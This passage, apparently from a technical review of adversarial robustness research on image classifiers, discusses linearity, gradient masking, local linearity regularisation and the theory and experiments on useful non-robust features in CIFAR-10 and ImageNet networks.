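Li and colleagues then removed the linear weights of the final layer along with the requirement. The replacement layer compared the network's features with a set of reference points and responded less the further the features were from them, much like the RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under FGSM, accuracy levelled off well above that of an ordinary network, and confidence kept falling. This is the study's best support for linearity as a cause, but a bell-shaped response is almost flat far from its centre,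 so FGSM may have had little gradient to follow. Li and colleagues chose a weak attack because they thought a strong one might hide the differences between networks, so we can't tell whether the new layer removed adversarial examples or only made them harder for FGSM to find.

Li and colleagues obtained a cleaner result by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the data. They trained ResNet-50s on three tasks, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first task, the classes were bands of brightness, and each image was random noise within its band. The second used ordinary ImageNet categories, and the third used photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures. The brightness classifier was the most robust and the style classifier the least, which matches how far apart the classes are relative to the variation within each class. Making the brightness bands overlap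 reduced robustness. All three networks consist of the same nearly linear parts, yet they differ greatly in how easily FGSM fools them. On CIFAR-10, removing the training images that ten shallow classifiers had always misclassified made a network somewhat more robust.

### Nonlinearity that only hides the gradient

Based on their experiments with RBF networks, Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that better optimisation methods would one day make it possible to train more nonlinear networks that resist attack. Researchers have since produced many highly nonlinear networks, often by accident, but the nonlinearity has tended to make the attack fail without making the network robust.

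A gradient attack uses the slope of the loss to choose how to change an image. If the loss surface near the image is very uneven, the slope at the image is a poor guide to where the loss is higher, and an attack with few steps fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented defences that relied on it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

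Adversarial training can create the same problem when the training attack is too weak. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured it on CIFAR-10. For each image they searched the budget for the change δ at which the loss departs furthest from its tangent plane:

γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

They trained WideResNet-28-10s with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD and computed γ on the training images for a budget of 8/255. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the tangent plane useless for predicting the loss.

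With a one-step attack, training only lowers the loss at the point the attack reaches. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the image leads to a point where the loss is low. The curved surface is enough to stop FGSM, but an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can still find high loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget. This failure can appear suddenly during training, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. It is also a reason to be cautious about the early success of FGSM training on MNIST, which was tested with FGSM as well.

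### Training for local linearity

Qin and colleagues turned γ into a training method. From its definition, any change δ within the budget satisfies

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right is the change in loss that the slope predicts, and γ covers the error in that prediction. If both are small, no attack within the budget can raise the loss by much. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both γ and the slope term at the point where the linear prediction is least accurate. Finding that point still takes an inner search, but with far fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training needs. On ImageNet this made training five times as fast.

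They compared LLR with their own versions of three other methods: adversarial training with PGD; TRADES, which sets an explicit trade-off between clean and robust accuracy; and CURE, which penalises the curvature of the loss and comes from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). All the networks below are WideResNet-28-8s with a smooth version of ReLU, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The strongest attack aims at every wrong class in turn.

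| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a weak 20-step attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack but loses eight points under the stronger one, while LLR loses about three. A deeper WideResNet-40-8 reached 52.81% with LLR and 49.79% with adversarial training. These were leading results in 2019 but are far below today's best. LLR's advantage over TRADES is only about two points. CURE's result may be more informative, because standard training leaves almost no accuracy at this perturbation size and CURE's penalty on curvature raised it to 45%.

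The CURE paper calls this outcome "somewhat surprising" because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to linearity, but here a network had to become more linear to resist them.

Penalising nonlinearity also reduces the slope, for a simple reason. The loss can never be negative. If a network is confident and correct, its loss at x is already close to zero. A steep slope there would mean that a step in the opposite direction, −δ, takes the tangent plane well below zero. The actual loss cannot follow it, so γ must be large. In symbols, since L(x − δ) ≥ 0,

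δ·∇L(x) ≤ L(x) + γ.

If γ and the clean loss are both small, the slope must therefore be small too. Qin and colleagues derived a bound of this kind. In their experiments, penalizing γ alone was enough to make networks robust, but penalizing the slope as well worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

### Straight scores, curved loss

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is about the network's scores, whereas LLR and CURE penalise curvature in the loss. The loss is a curved function of the scores, so it would curve even if the scores were perfectly linear in the input. This difference explains most of the apparent contradiction between these training results and the linear explanation.

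A large γ can mean that the scores are nonlinear in the input, as in networks trained with one-step attacks, or that they are linear but steep. Logistic regression can show the second case, because its score is exactly linear in the input. If s is the score in favour of the correct class, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), so an image with s = 5 has a loss of about 0.007. If an attacker can lower the score by 10, to −5, the loss rises to about 5.0, whereas the tangent plane at the original image predicts only 0.07. So γ is at least 4.9, even though the score is linear.

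CURE also rests on the finding that the loss curves most sharply along its own gradient. This is true of logistic regression too, because its loss doesn't change in directions perpendicular to the weights. A penalty on the curvature of the loss would make a steep linear classifier less steep and more robust, but the classifier would still be linear.

For a classifier with linear scores, the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary with another class equals the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of that gap's slopes. Halving the slopes while keeping the gap doubles the change an attacker needs. The linear SVM in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white toy problem had no adversarial examples because its score gap was large compared with its slopes.

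A steep slope relative to the gap therefore makes a network vulnerable, but linearity alone does not. Near-linear scores do help an attacker, because thousands of small effects can add up without levelling off and a single gradient computation reveals most of the useful direction. This holds only loosely for standard CIFAR-10 networks, given how much Sotoudeh and Thakur found the gradient to change. The linear explanation also does not explain why training on photographs of cats and ships would make the scores so sensitive to changes that people can hardly see.

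## What is a non-robust feature, and why would a classifier use one?

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the source of this sensitivity in the photographs, specifically in patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse. They made this idea precise by defining when a feature is useful and when it is robust.

### Usefulness, with and without an attacker

In this framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number. The number could measure how furry an animal looks, or something people have no word for. For simplicity, there are two classes, labeled y = +1 (say, frogs) and y = −1 (trucks). Every feature is shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one across the dataset. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the class scores, and the classifier computes a weighted sum of them.

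A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E is the average over all images and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. If the two classes are equally common, the average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label, so it cannot exceed 1. Reversing the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful.

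A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ ranges over the changes that the perturbation budget allows. The attacker looks at each image separately and chooses the change that does the most harm to this one feature. If the feature still agrees with the label on average, it is robust.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Its average under attack is therefore negative, which means that an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average, not just weaken it.

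Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget as well as on the images. The same feature can be robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and non-robust at 0.5. People choose these budgets to cover changes that humans overlook, which is why Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

A useful feature also predicts the class only on average, so it can point to the wrong class on some unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features mislead standard networks on some ordinary photographs.

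### Why ordinary training treats them alike

Ilyas and colleagues used a very simple loss to show what standard training rewards. If the classifier gives feature f the weight w_f, and the two classes are equally common, the loss is

−E[y · Σ w_f f(x)] = −Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)].

A feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, so two features that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label lower the loss equally, even if one is the outline of a truck and the other is a faint texture that an attacker could reverse. Practical losses such as cross-entropy also depend on how features combine, but they too are computed from unaltered images, so they don't measure what an attacker could do.

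Adversarial training replaces x with the x + δ in the budget that gives the highest loss. For a classifier with a single feature and a positive weight w, the loss becomes −w times the feature's average under attack. If the feature is non-robust, that average is negative, so any positive weight raises the loss and the best weight is zero. With several features the calculation is less simple, because the attacker has to find one δ that works against the whole weighted sum.

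### One sturdy feature and 3,072 weak ones

A year earlier, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had invented a dataset in which all this can be worked out exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

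Suppose p = 0.95, so the robust feature x₁ agrees with the label 95% of the time. Suppose also that there are d = 3,072 weak features, as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that η = 3/√3072, or about 0.054. The sign of any one weak feature then matches the label only 52% of the time.

Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. The average has a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that ignores the sturdy feature and uses only this average is right 99.87% of the time.

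An attacker who can change every number by up to 2η, or about 0.108, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This change is much smaller than each weak feature's random variation, but it moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives them the distribution they would have for the other class. The sturdy feature keeps its sign, because the attacker can lower it from 1 only to 0.892, or raise it from −1 only to −0.892.

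| | Sturdy feature | One weak feature | Average of the weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, no attack | 95% | 52.2% | 99.87% |
| Correct sign, under attack | 95% | 47.8% | 0.13% |
| Usefulness, no attack | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness, under attack | 0.79 | −0.054 | −0.95 |

By the definitions above, the average is a useful, non-robust feature, and it is more useful than the robust one.

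More training data would not stop a classifier from relying on the weak features. The most accurate classifier follows Bayes' rule, adding up the evidence from each feature as log-odds. The robust feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. On a typical input the weak features together contribute 18, so they nearly always outweigh it. Under attack they contribute about −18, and even the most accurate classifier gives the wrong answer.

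### The same arithmetic as the linear explanation

This classifier is linear, and the attack is FGSM. If every weak feature has a weight of size m, the score on a typical input is about 166m, and the attack shifts it by about 333m.

The linear explanation describes how the shifts add up, and the feature explanation adds the reason the classifier has those weights. In Tanay and Griffin's objection, the score grew in proportion to the number of inputs, so it kept pace with the shift from an attack. Here each weak feature carries less information as the number of them rises, since η = 3/√d. The score therefore grows only as √d, while an attack of fixed size still shifts it in proportion to d. An attack also needs the weights to line up poorly with any single input, and they do because each weak feature is mostly noise. Dropping the weak features would lower the classifier's accuracy by nearly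 five percentage points.

The model may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution would rely on the weak features, so the same shift would fool them all.

### Can any classifier avoid the problem?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this dataset. With p = 0.95, a classifier with clean error rate e has robust accuracy of at most 19e against an attacker with a budget of 2η. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% at 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% at 96%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the robust feature.

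The proof depends on inputs whose sturdy and weak features disagree. Without an attack, they disagree in the 5% of cases where the sturdy feature is wrong, so the weak features indicate the correct answer. The attack makes them disagree in the 95% of cases where the sturdy feature is right, so the weak features indicate the wrong answer. The two kinds of input look identical, so a classifier that gets the clean ones right must get the attacked ones wrong. Each percentage point of robust accuracy gained on the attacked inputs lowers accuracy on the clean ones by a nineteenth of a point. The argument also applies to nonlinear classifiers.

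With a slightly larger η of at least 4/√d, standard training of a linear SVM gave more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave 95% for both when p = 0.95, because it set every weak weight to zero. A weak feature with weight w adds ηw on average to the score for the correct class, but an attacker with a budget of 2η can subtract 2ηw. The sturdy feature is worth keeping because it adds 0.9w on average, and an attacker with a budget of 0.108 can subtract only 0.108w.

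The conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of this dataset, and non-robust features don't always cause it. Ilyas and colleagues gave a two-coordinate example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training doesn't find that classifier, because a fragile second coordinate also predicts the label and the learned boundary tilts to use it. Adversarial training finds the robust boundary without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, as one would expect from the toy model.

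### Weak features in real images

In the toy model, the weak features are independent of one another within each class, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so averaging thousands of pixels removes much less noise than averaging thousands of independent numbers. We therefore need evidence that real images contain enough separate weak signals to matter.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for non-robust features using linear classifiers that distinguished MNIST 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. The SVM calculation implies that, under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a pixel is worth using only if its average product with the label, E[y · xᵢ], has an absolute value of at least about ε. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels well below this threshold, while the adversarially trained one gave those pixels no weight.

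They then trained classifiers in the standard way on only the pixels that best predicted the label. With few pixels, these classifiers were more robust than adversarially trained ones. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. But some of the weakest correlations may be accidents of a limited training set, just as fair coin tosses rarely give exactly equal heads and tails. Those pixels would fit Tanay and Griffin's account of overfitting better than the idea of a useful feature.

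Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, carried out a similar search on CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs. He considered linear features, which multiply the pixel values by a list of weights a, add up the products and divide by their standard deviation. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / sd(a·x).

For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖a‖∗ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the second term is εmn divided by the feature's standard deviation across images. For an ℓ2 budget, ‖a‖∗ is the ordinary length of a. If that length is 1, the second term is ε divided by the standard deviation of the images in direction a. At the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a feature with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore robust only if that standard deviation is above 1.

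Goh measured how useful and how robust each singular vector of the data is. The singular vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Directions that capture fine detail were less robust but also less useful. He found no single direction that was both clearly useful and fragile.

Goh could, however, build a useful non-robust feature by following the toy model. He discarded every direction above a chosen level of robustness and added up the rest, reversing signs where necessary so that they all pointed towards the same label. So even a linear method can extract such a feature from CIFAR-10 photographs, although this doesn't establish that deep networks use the one he built.

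### Two clouds and two measures of distance

The toy dataset has only two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues generalised it to two normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance, so that each class forms an elongated cloud of points. The classifier learns the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then assigns each input to the class that makes that input more probable.

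If the coordinates vary independently, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance. For example, a wide coordinate might have class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a narrow one might have class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In both, the class means lie two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative. But the weight is 1/0.25 = 4 on the wide coordinate and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 on the narrow one.

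The classifier is right 99.8% of the time when it uses both coordinates and 97.7% when it uses only the wide one. However, with both, its boundary passes only 0.2 from each class mean, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can reduce its accuracy to about 49% by moving inputs almost entirely along the narrow coordinate.

The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's budget is set in ordinary units. A step of 0.2 along the narrow coordinate is small in ordinary units but covers four standard deviations, the whole gap between the class means. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a small step in ordinary units covers many standard deviations.

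The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues makes this precise for an attacker who is penalized for larger changes instead of being held to a fixed limit. The extra loss this attacker causes depends on the covariance of the data. For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor.

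Their second theorem describes what adversarial training learns. The mean stays the same, but each direction's true variance v is replaced by a larger one:

v_robust = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4).

With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives back v. As the training budget grows, λ shrinks and 1/λ grows relative to v. The classifier's measure of distance becomes a blend of the one based on v and the attacker's. When 1/λ is large enough, all directions have nearly the same learned variance, and the classifier measures distance much as the attacker does.

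In the two-coordinate example, λ = 10 corresponds to attacks of length about 0.33 during training. The learned variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.117 for the narrow coordinate and from 0.25 to 0.43 for the wide one. The weights become about 0.85 for the narrow coordinate and 2.3 for the wide one. Clean accuracy drops from 99.8% to 98.1%, but accuracy under the attack of length 0.2 rises from 49% to 95%.

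A third theorem shows that, for the least favourable choice of class means, adversarial training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line joining the means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 79 to 14 degrees. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar effect in CIFAR-10 networks. The loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the image, while those of standard networks looked like noise.

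In both the boundary tilting account and this one, the boundary leans towards directions in which the data hardly vary, but the accounts differ over the cause. In this model, a classifier that uses the true mean and covariance gives no weight to a coordinate with little variance that doesn't separate the classes, because that coordinate has a mean of zero. The boundary therefore tilts only where tilting improves accuracy, and it does so even with unlimited data.

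The theorems have limited implications for real attacks because of their attacker's goal. The attacker tries to make each input improbable for its own class by pushing it away from the class mean, on whichever side it already lies. This increases the apparent spread of the data, so the learned variances grow. An attacker who wants a wrong label would always push towards the other class. The proof of the second theorem also limits the average squared length of the attacks rather than the length of each one, but this difference disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

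### A fragile part attached to a sturdy one

Goh also found that the definition includes features that nobody would want to call fragile signals. For example, a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a feature that is uncorrelated with the label but very easy to change can be both useful and non-robust.

Suppose that r has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, that u is unrelated to r, and that an attacker can move u by five standard deviations. The mixture (r + u)/√2 has a correlation of 0.64 with the label, and all of its predictive power comes from r. The attacker can still lower the mixture by about 3.5 on every image without changing r, which makes the mixture's average under attack strongly negative.

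If all of a network's non-robust features were mixtures of this kind, removing u from each would improve both accuracy and robustness. Adversarial vulnerability would then be a flaw in the network, and the claim that fragile patterns help to classify images would be wrong.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the definition of a non-robust feature allows such mixtures, but argues that the team's experiments rule them out as the explanation. The team had trained networks on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class. An attack on a mixture would change only u and leave r pointing to the original class. A network trained on those images would learn to associate r with the wrong label, and so fail on ordinary test images. The team's networks instead classified ordinary images far better than chance.

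That answer shows that the attacks changed at least some patterns that really predict the label, but other non-robust features in a network could still be mixtures. Goh considered finding a short definition that separates the two cases an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the framework needed one.

Non-robust features could also be small parts of the patterns that people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of these features respond to details such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the label but are small enough for an attacker to alter. The features could instead respond to quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

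Researchers tested whether non-robust features are unrelated to the features an adversarially trained network uses. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on data in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features predicted the label, then tested it on images rebuilt so that only the adversarially trained network's features remained useful. The network scored between 21% and 23%. If the two sets of features were unrelated, it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing.

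Some robust features may have leaked into the training data, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with training data in which robust features pointed to the wrong class. That should have pushed the score below 10%, the level expected from guessing, but it was between 11% and 14%. The margin over guessing is small, but it suggests that some non-robust features overlap with what a person would recognise in the picture.

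## Can a network learn CIFAR-10 from adversarial perturbations alone?

The definition of a non-robust feature leaves open whether deep networks use any. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in two experiments by changing the training images. In the first they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, and in the second they tried to make non-robust features the only useful guide to the label. Each time they trained a new network on the changed images in the standard way and tested it on the original test images.

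### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that the features it relies on are mostly robust. They wanted a training set in which those features predict the label as well as before and all other features don't predict it at all. The procedure is as follows:

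1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, using seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Write g(x) for the outputs of its last layer before the class scores.
2. Take a training image x with label y. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as the starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent to make ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x′ is the changed image. Take 1,000 steps, each with an ℓ2 length of 0.1, and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.
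4. Store x′ with the label y, and repeat for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new ResNet-50 on the stored images in the standard way.

Suppose x is a frog and the starting image is a ship. The robust network computes nearly the same features for the finished image as for the frog, and the finished image is labeled "frog". Anything left over from the ship cannot help predict the label, because the starting image was chosen independently of it. Step 3 has no perturbation budget, so the image can change a great deal. The method assumes that gradient descent does not change the features outside g, which the researchers could not enforce directly.

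They repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one. They also ran both versions with random noise as the starting image, which took 10,000 steps.

| Network that supplied the features | Starting image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Random photograph | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust | Noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
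| Standard | Random photograph | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard | Noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

None of the four new networks was trained against attacks. Those trained on the "robustified" images still classified nearly half the test images correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for standard training on the original photographs. Gradient masking could make the networks look more robust than they are, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a different attack loss. Accuracy dropped by no more than two percentage points and then levelled off.

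The new networks are much less robust than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that supplied the features, whose accuracy under attack was 82.48% and 70.90% at the two budgets. Part of the gap comes from overfitting. Under attack at a budget of 0.25, the new network classified about 77% of its training images correctly, but only 62% of new images made from the test set by the same procedure. Its accuracy under the same attack fell to 48% on the original test photographs, so the difference between rebuilt and real images accounts for a similar loss.

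These results count against any explanation based on the network alone. The same architecture, loss and optimiser produced either a partly robust network or a non-robust one, depending on the training images. Engstrom and colleagues treat the robustified set as a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient, such as ResNets or stochastic gradient descent, causes vulnerability regardless of the dataset. Those ingredients include the near-linear units that Goodfellow and colleagues thought were the cause, so this is further evidence that near-linearity alone does not make a network vulnerable.

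The images made from the standard network's features mostly still look like the starting photograph, so a person could see a ship labelled "frog". A network trained on them nevertheless labelled 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When the starting point was noise instead of a photograph, accuracy was only 45.60%, perhaps because the finished images were too unlike photographs.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

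The second experiment keeps the visible change within the usual ℓ2 budget, so that the attack itself must supply the link between image and label:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. Take a training image x with label y and choose a target class t. In one version of the dataset, t is a random choice from the ten classes. In the other, t is always the class after y in CIFAR-10's list, so that frogs become horses, horses become ships, and trucks go back to the start of the list and become airplanes.
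3. Run PGD for 100 steps of length 0.1 to lower the network's loss for class t, keeping the total change within an ℓ2 length of 0.5.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, then test it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

The frogs in the next-class set still look like frogs to a person, but they are all labeled "horse". A person who learned the classes from these images would mislabel every test image. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly when trained on this set and 63.3% when trained on the set with random targets. Guessing would give 10%.

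The attack must have changed something that also predicts the class in ordinary photographs. If it had only added a pattern equally common in horses and frogs, the new network would have done no better than guessing on real horses. Engstrom and colleagues use this contrast to argue that vulnerability doesn't come only from faulty networks that are too sensitive to irrelevant patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same effect on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger ones. Accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training, although the ℓ2 budget for this dataset was 3. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set whose images differ slightly from the originals. The random-target network scored 55% and the next-class network 44%. Both scores were higher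 than expected from the networks' CIFAR-10 results, so the effect is not limited to one heavily used test set.

### Why the next-class version is the stricter test

Even when the target labels are random, the attack can make a robust feature slightly predictive of them. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature f that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by at most 0.1. This feature is clearly robust. With random labels, f is uncorrelated with the label at first, since half the cats are labeled "dog". But the attack moves f by 0.1 towards each image's label, so the average product of f and the label rises from 0 to 0.1.

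That faint correlation is in the right direction, and a classifier that gives f any positive weight will label every unaltered cat and dog correctly. It could therefore pass the test by using a robust feature that a person would recognise, which the experiment was meant to exclude.

With only two classes, cat and dog, the next-class rule swaps the labels, so the average product starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A classifier trained on these images would give f a negative weight and misclassify every ordinary cat and dog. In the ten-class dataset, the visible object also consistently points to the wrong label, so robust features should push test accuracy below 10%. The 43.7% accuracy must come from something else in the images, which the network learned despite a strong, misleading signal.

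To measure how much the network relied on each signal, Ilyas and colleagues tested it again on the same photographs, but counted a prediction as correct if it was the class *after* the true one. They also repeated the whole experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network.

| Perturbations computed on | Target class | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
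|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Standard network | Next class | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust network | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Robust network | Next class | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from a robust network, the new network learned from the visible objects, as a person would have. It called frogs horses, and its answers matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. A perturbation of length 0.5 seldom changes a robust network's answer, so these perturbations gave the new network little to learn from compared with the visible objects. This control also shows that the labels and the training procedure alone do not produce the 43.7% result.

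The network trained on the standard network's perturbations relied only slightly on the visible objects in its training images, such as frogs. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 6% of its answers would have matched the shifted label, but 16.2% did. Some of this difference may arise because some neighbouring classes in the list are easy to confuse anyway, such as airplanes and automobiles on plain backgrounds.

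A network that relies more on the perturbation than on the visible object in this dataset may not do so in ordinary training. The attack pushes each image towards its target class over 100 steps, which may well make the non-robust features stronger and more consistent than in any natural photograph.

### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the loophole matters. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could verify their robustness by calculation instead of relying on an attack. He then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

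The model scored 23.5% on the random-target set, so robust features alone can raise accuracy well above chance. On the next-class set it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features predict the wrong class.

Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% appears to be for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%, which is 53.3 points above guessing. The leaked features account for at least 13.5 of those points, or about a quarter. Goh called this a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more. But he verified robustness only for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25, half the limit used to make the datasets, so some of his features might not count as robust at 0.5.

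Perturbations made with a robust network can change little besides robust features. A ResNet-50 trained on these sets reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets, close to Goh's 23.5% and 6.81%. The match may be partly coincidence, since the ResNet-50 is deep and Goh's classifier is linear, but both results suggest that leakage occurs with random targets and not with next-class targets.

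Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and said it was one of their main reasons for building the next-class set. They argued that the random-target set still shows that PGD alters real features of the data, and that a network can learn from images that look mislabelled to people. They base their stronger claim, that non-robust features are enough to classify new images, on the next-class set. Goh agreed that the next-class results are stronger evidence, and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy.

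### Is the second network only copying the first?

The perturbations come from a network that had already learned CIFAR-10 from correct labels, so they may only transmit what that network learned. The experiment would then show that one network can copy another, without revealing anything about the data. Eric Wallace raised this possibility in a comment on the work. He showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images that a first network mislabelled. In one of his examples, a network learned to classify MNIST digits by training on pictures of clothing.

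Distillation trains one network to imitate another, and Ilyas and colleagues had already described their robustified set as a form of it. Their version changes only the training images, while distillation usually changes the training objective or replaces the labels.

Engstrom and colleagues distinguish copying the first network's weights from other ways the second network could copy it. Copied weights can't explain why the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures, because their weights then don't correspond. About d + 1 labelled points can be enough to determine a linear classifier with d inputs, but deep networks are far more flexible, and earlier researchers had failed to reconstruct even a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

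The second network might instead learn to use the same features as the first. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say this is their own hypothesis. Copying a feature helps on real test images only if the feature predicts the label there. In their example, the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse in a field as a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes will also learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and will often be right, because frogs do appear against green backgrounds.

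This reply is enough to support the paper's claim, because a copied flaw would not have produced 43.7% accuracy on photographs that neither network had trained on. The reply does not show whether a network would find the same features without a first network to amplify them. However, the first network learned them from ordinary photographs, which is some evidence that it would.

### Sufficient for classification, but not the only cause

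Together, the next-class set and its controls show that CIFAR-10 contains patterns that predict the label, that a standard attack on a standard network changes them, and that a new network can learn from those changes to classify ordinary photographs far better than chance. Overfitting cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because accidents of the training set would not have helped on new images.

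This result doesn't show that every adversarial example works by changing a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues state that vulnerability may have other causes, and Preetum Nakkiran has built perturbations that fool a network, but a second network trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues later wrote that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be flaws in a network, or that these examples result purely from the dataset. A dataset may contain useful, fragile patterns that only some architectures can learn.

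The 43.7% measures what a second network could learn from changes of length 0.5, added to images that pointed to the wrong class. It does not measure how much a standard network depends on such patterns when it classifies an unaltered photograph. A different attack or training schedule would give a different number.

### How a perturbation can contain a class

The experiments show that a network can learn something from perturbations, but they don't explain how such a small change can contain information about a whole class. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) offers an explanation for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. The network uses leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero, and its output weights are fixed.

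Write x₁, …, x_N for the training images and y₁, …, y_N for their labels, each +1 or −1. If the images are nearly perpendicular to one another and training goes on indefinitely, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues implies that the network labels any image z by the sign of

s·z, where s = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N,

and every λ is positive. The network is not linear, but its decision boundary is. The list s is a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

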